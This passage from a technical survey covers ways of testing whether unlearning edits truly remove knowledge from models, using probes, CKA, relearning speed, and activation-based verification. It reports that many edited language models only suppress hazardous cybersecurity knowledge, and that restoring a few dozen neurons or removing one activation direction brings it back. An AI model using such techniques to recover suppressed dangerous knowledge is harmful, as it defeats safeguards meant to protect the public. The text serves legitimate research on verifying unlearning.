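The table below includes three of the seven edits. SCRUB trains the edited model to agree with the original on retained images and disagree on forgotten ones. SSD dampens the weights that matter most for the forgotten images, and POUR-P changes only the activations just before the last layer. For the last column, the researchers froze each network and trained a new last layer, called a linear probe, on labeled pictures of all ten classes, including airplanes.

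| Model | Accuracy on airplanes | Similarity to retrained models | Probe's accuracy on airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |

All three edits look perfect judging by outputs alone, but the edited models' activations for airplanes are much less similar to the retrained models' than the control's are. Most pairs of retrained models had similarities between 0.78 and 0.84, so random variation in training doesn't explain the gap.

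However, a low similarity doesn't mean that more of the concept is left. SCRUB had a lower similarity than the original model, but the probe recognized almost the same share of airplanes in its activations as in the retrained model's. POUR-P was more similar to the retrained models, but the probe recognized nearly twice as many airplanes in its activations. An edit called UNSIR had a similarity of 0.017, mainly because it damaged the network so badly that accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 28%. CKA can also miss a real difference. With the usual centering, which subtracts the average activation first, CKA would be exactly 1 for the airplanes in the theorem's example because z₀ is the same for all of them.

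The probe scored 45% on the retrained model, which never learned the class. Guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so features learned from other classes must help the probe, as they apparently did in Dehghani and colleagues' experiment. A tester who expected complete removal to bring the probe down to 10% would have wrongly failed this model.

The researchers then trained the models on five airplanes. Seven of the ten retrained models learned to recognize at least 90% of new airplanes, after 44–48 passes through the data. The SSD model took 25–35 passes and kept an accuracy of about 79–83% on the other classes, so it did relearn airplanes faster. SCRUB took only 4–5 passes, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to 0%, so it may have been labeling everything an airplane.

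These numbers come from classifiers that lost a whole class, so they can't be used to predict the results for a generator that loses a style. The theorem's construction also carries over to some generators better than to others. Stable Diffusion 1.4's network ends by reducing 320 values at each location to 4, so its last activations can vary a great deal without affecting the picture. Language models usually expand their last activations instead. GPT-2 Small turns 768 activations into scores for about 50,000 tokens, and a step like that generally has no vector z₀ for the construction to use. Earlier layers can still hold information that later layers discard.

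### Activations that are independent of the concept

The strongest condition on activations doesn't require a second model. Let Z be the activations and C the concept, for example whether an input is a picture of an airplane. The condition is that Z has the same distribution whatever the value of C. In terms of divergences,

I(Z; C) = Σ P(c) KL(P(Z | c)‖P(Z)) = 0.

No probe of Z can then recover the concept, because of the data-processing inequality. A probe computes its output from Z, so the output also has the same distribution for every value of C. No probe, however complex, can be more accurate than always guessing the most common value of C.

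Most methods with a mathematical guarantee meet a much weaker condition. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) changes the activations as little as possible while making their mean the same for every value of the concept. This stops linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the activations, from recovering the concept. Nonlinear probes can still recover it, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026).

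One activation is enough for an example. Suppose it is always 0 when the concept is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when the concept is present. Its mean is 0 either way, so LEACE would leave it alone. If half the inputs contain the concept, a least-squares linear probe has a slope of

Cov(Z, C) / Var(Z) = 0 / 0.5 = 0,

and gives every input the same score. A probe that squares the activation gets the right answer every time. The mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is all there is to know about C. (Even a cutoff at 0.5 would be right 75% of the time. The guarantee is only that a linear probe trained with a standard loss does no better than a constant.)

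Simai and colleagues aim for full independence. They train an encoder that turns a language model's activations X into new values Z, and a decoder that tries to rebuild X from Z and the concept's value. The loss is

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z, C),

where HSIC is a kernel measure of dependence. With a characteristic kernel, it is zero only if Z and C are independent. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, no probe of Z can recover the concept, and Z keeps everything else that was in X.

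The proof assumes that the activations are a one-to-one function of the concept and a remainder that is independent of it. Real data often violate this assumption. In one experiment by Simai and colleagues, the concept is a person's gender and the useful information is the person's profession. If most nurses in the data are women, removing all the information about gender also removes some information about profession. In simulations, small violations caused only small losses. Simai and colleagues also note that the guarantee covers activations that meet the conditions exactly, and that training may not produce such activations.

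Even if Z were perfectly independent of the concept, the concept would not be removed from the model. The original network still computes X, and anyone with its weights can skip the encoder. The decoder can also put the concept back. If it receives Z and the value "female", it produces activations like those for a woman with the same profession. Simai and colleagues present this as an extra feature, but it also means that the system's weights still contain the information the encoder removed from Z.

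Requiring independence can also be too strict. A prompt that names Van Gogh will produce different activations from one that doesn't, even in a model that has never seen his work, because the words are different. A tester who used "the prompt names Van Gogh" as the concept would therefore find that activations depend on the concept in every model. For facts, the right variable is the correct answer, as in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal.

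### Testing the tests

Testers usually have to decide whether a probe found nothing because there was nothing to find. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked several internal tests on models whose contents were known. Kaleem taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to remove 48 of these facts. The two important controls were a model retrained without the 48 facts and an edited model whose lower layers Kaleem had frozen. The activations in those layers were identical to the original model's, so the facts had to still be there.

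To compare two models, Kaleem used the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten person gets a higher score from one model than another such person gets from the other. A value of 0.5 means that the test can't tell the models apart. When the score was whether the model gave the right city, the frozen-layer models and the retrained one were almost indistinguishable, at 0.51–0.58. Linear probes of the last layer separated them, at 0.81–0.89. Kaleem also trained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured the improvement on the other half. This relearning test separated the models too, at 0.65–0.80.

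These results show that probes can find facts that an edit has only suppressed. But when Kaleem applied the same tests to NPO and RMU on Qwen3, the results conflicted. Probes of the last layer gave 0.57–0.62 for NPO and 0.50 for RMU, so the facts appeared to be gone. Relearning gave 0.58–0.61 for NPO and 0.82 for RMU. With 48 people, the standard error is around 0.06, so the evidence that NPO left something behind is fairly weak for any single model. The evidence is strong for RMU, which removed what a linear probe could read but left something that made relearning fast.

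A simpler test identified every edited model without internal measurements. Kaleem measured the probability of the right city, rather than checking whether it was the model's first choice. In GPT-2, the average log probability was −9 for the retrained model, but −33 and −36 for two NPO models. Never having learned where someone was born would not explain such a low probability. Some of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of the right city for invented people that no model had learned about. But the drop was larger for the people the models were trained to forget, by 8–10 nats in GPT-2 and 13–32 in Qwen3.

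For these models, the divergence would be near zero if the concept measure recorded only the model's first choice, but large if it recorded the probability of the right answer. A better output test is therefore worth trying before concluding that an internal one is needed.

### Twenty-three edited language models

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion about larger models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They examined public models that developers had edited to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the editing methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

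Infobae's news report *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a study in which Shone and Dunlap tested 23 edited models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. On the standard test, accuracy had fallen toward the level of guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

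This also measures outputs. Feng, Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern after relearning, when models often chose the right letter but didn't rank the written answer first. Testing in only one format can therefore miss knowledge that the other would reveal. The figure of 14 also needs a comparison with models that never saw the material, because some wrong answers are easy to rule out from general knowledge or their wording.

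The internal measurements help to explain how the models lose points without losing the answers. Infobae describes two mechanisms:

- In the models with the best scores on the standard test, the edit blocks the answer from forming. Certain neurons become 20 to 100 times as active on cybersecurity text as before, but remain weak on other text. Their activity adds noise that disrupts the calculation.
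- After gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (an edit designed to resist later tampering), the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. These edits also affect text on other subjects.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, reported a finding that resembles blocked formation. RMU floods the activations with "junk" when the text is hazardous, and removing the junk mostly restores the model's coherence, according to the note. The evidence on late suppression is less consistent. In Kaleem's Qwen3 models, NPO made the right city less probable in the middle layers as well as at the end. The difference may arise because Kaleem's models learned their facts in a short extra round of training.

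Shone and Dunlap also tried to reverse the edits. In some models, restoring a small group of neurons to their pre-edit state brought back many of the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. In some cases, a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons were enough. The restored values come from the original model, though, so they might contain some of the answers. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because the answers could be concentrated in the neurons that the edit changed most.

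Another of Shone and Dunlap's experiments avoids this problem. On cybersecurity questions, the edits shifted the models' activations in a consistent direction, and the researchers removed that direction. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first then rose from 32–47% to 72–84% for K-FADE and another method, CUT. Removing a single direction can hardly supply the answers to hundreds of questions, so the models must still have had them.

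These results concern particular models and methods, as the business magazine Inc. Russia notes, so they don't prove that removal is impossible. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge completely if that knowledge wasn't in the data chosen for removal, and they suggest isolating dangerous knowledge during training instead.

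### Comparing forgotten examples with retained ones

Almost any edit moves activations, so a tester needs to know whether those for the forgotten examples have moved in the right way. Some methods use retained examples as a baseline. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compare an edited model with a retrained one that started from the same random weights. For each example, they calculate the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, which is 1 if the activations point in the same direction. Their main score is

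M₂ = average similarity for forgotten examples − median similarity for retained examples.

If the forgotten examples average 0.95 and the median for the retained ones is 0.97, M₂ is −0.02. Cosma and Finke interpret a negative value as a sign of residue from the forgotten data, and zero as a match with retraining.

They tested four edits on small networks trained on ten datasets of records, such as incomes and medical cases, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the records to be forgotten. All four passed the usual output tests, including one in which an attacker tries to guess whether a record was in the training data. M₂ was significantly different from zero in 10 of the 12 combinations of edit and forget fraction. The residues were small, however, and depended on whether the formula used the median or the mean as its baseline. In a related analysis that pooled all the runs, all 12 combinations were significant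 with the median, but only 3 were significant with the mean, and 5 changed sign.

A second score, M₄, needs no retrained model. For each forgotten example, the tester measures the distance from its activations to those of the most similar retained example, then calculates the share of retained examples whose nearest neighbor is at least that far away. Cosma and Finke expect an average of 0.50 after successful removal. Higher values suggest that the examples are still memorized, and lower values suggest that the edit moved their activations too far from those of the retained examples. In a network trained to recognize faces, none of the edits they tried brought M₄ back to 0.50. They caution that the score can detect memorization only if memorization affects distances between activations.

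Both scores suit randomly chosen records better than concepts. Random forgotten records resemble the retained ones, so a retrained model should treat the two groups alike. A concept is different because its examples resemble each other. In the airplane experiment, the control's CKA with the retrained models was 0.800 for airplanes and 0.926 for the other classes. Retrained models' representations are evidently less similar for a class that none of them has seen. If cosine similarity behaves similarly, M₂ would be negative for a model with no trace of airplanes. A tester would then have to compare M₂ with its value for a second retrained model instead of with zero.

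A provider who controls a model's outputs can make them pass an output test without changing the activations behind them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, therefore propose a test of activations called Representation Unlearning Verification. It compares the edited model with the original in four steps:

1. Run both models on the forgotten examples and on an equal number of retained ones. If the request concerns individual examples, choose retained examples from the same classes.
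2. For each example, measure four changes: which neurons are active, how far the activations have moved, which reference examples are nearest, and how close the nearest examples of the same class are.
3. For each measure, subtract the average change for retained examples from the average for forgotten ones.
4. Shuffle the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to find out how large these gaps can be by chance. The edit passes if at least two of the four gaps are large enough to be unlikely by chance.

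The matched controls are the most useful part. If an edit moves all the activations by the same amount, the gaps are close to zero and the edit fails. In tests on image classifiers, the method averaged 95–99% accuracy and rejected more than 99% of submissions with forged outputs.

But the method can only show that an edit affected the forgotten examples in particular, not that the model now resembles one that never learned them. Zhou and colleagues count SSD as genuine unlearning based on their experiments, although the linear probe in *Erased, but Not Gone* recognized 70% of airplanes after that edit. Kaleem also tested a simpler rule, which required the activations for forgotten people to move at least 1.5 times as far as those for controls. It rejected a LEACE edit that provably removed all the linear information, and it accepted one of the Qwen3 models whose frozen lower layers still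 contained the facts.

### What internal tests cannot certify

Two models can have the same activations and outputs and still differ in how quickly they relearn. In the two-weight model, suppose the edit had disabled the detector instead of the connection after it. The edited version then has a = 0 and b = 1, and the version that never learned the pattern has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Every activation and output is zero in both, whatever the input. But the training formulas are symmetric in a and b, so the edited version still gets halfway to the target in 6 steps and the other still takes 31.

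For a real network, a tester can measure activations only on a sample of inputs, so a tester who finds zero difference on ordinary prompts still doesn't know what an artificial word might activate. A sample also can't establish exact independence, for the same reason it can't establish an exact zero for outputs. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because a different kind of probe might succeed. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore treats its comparison as one-sided. Activations outside the range of the retrained models are evidence of a mismatch, but activations inside it don't prove complete forgetting.

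According to Cosma and Finke, Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that comparing weights directly cannot certify unlearning. One reason to agree is that some claims about removal concern how a model was trained. If a developer promises to retrain without 50 of 5,000 Van Gogh pictures, the new model may be so close to the old one that someone who has only the finished weights can't tell whether the developer kept the promise. An auditor would need a procedure that can be checked, such as a record of which data went into each stage of training. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that tie a claim to stored training records or cryptographic proofs, but these need preparation and infrastructure that most model providers lack.

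An inspection also covers only the model that the provider hands over. The method of Zhou and colleagues assumes that the activations come from that model, and it doesn't check whether customers are using the same one.
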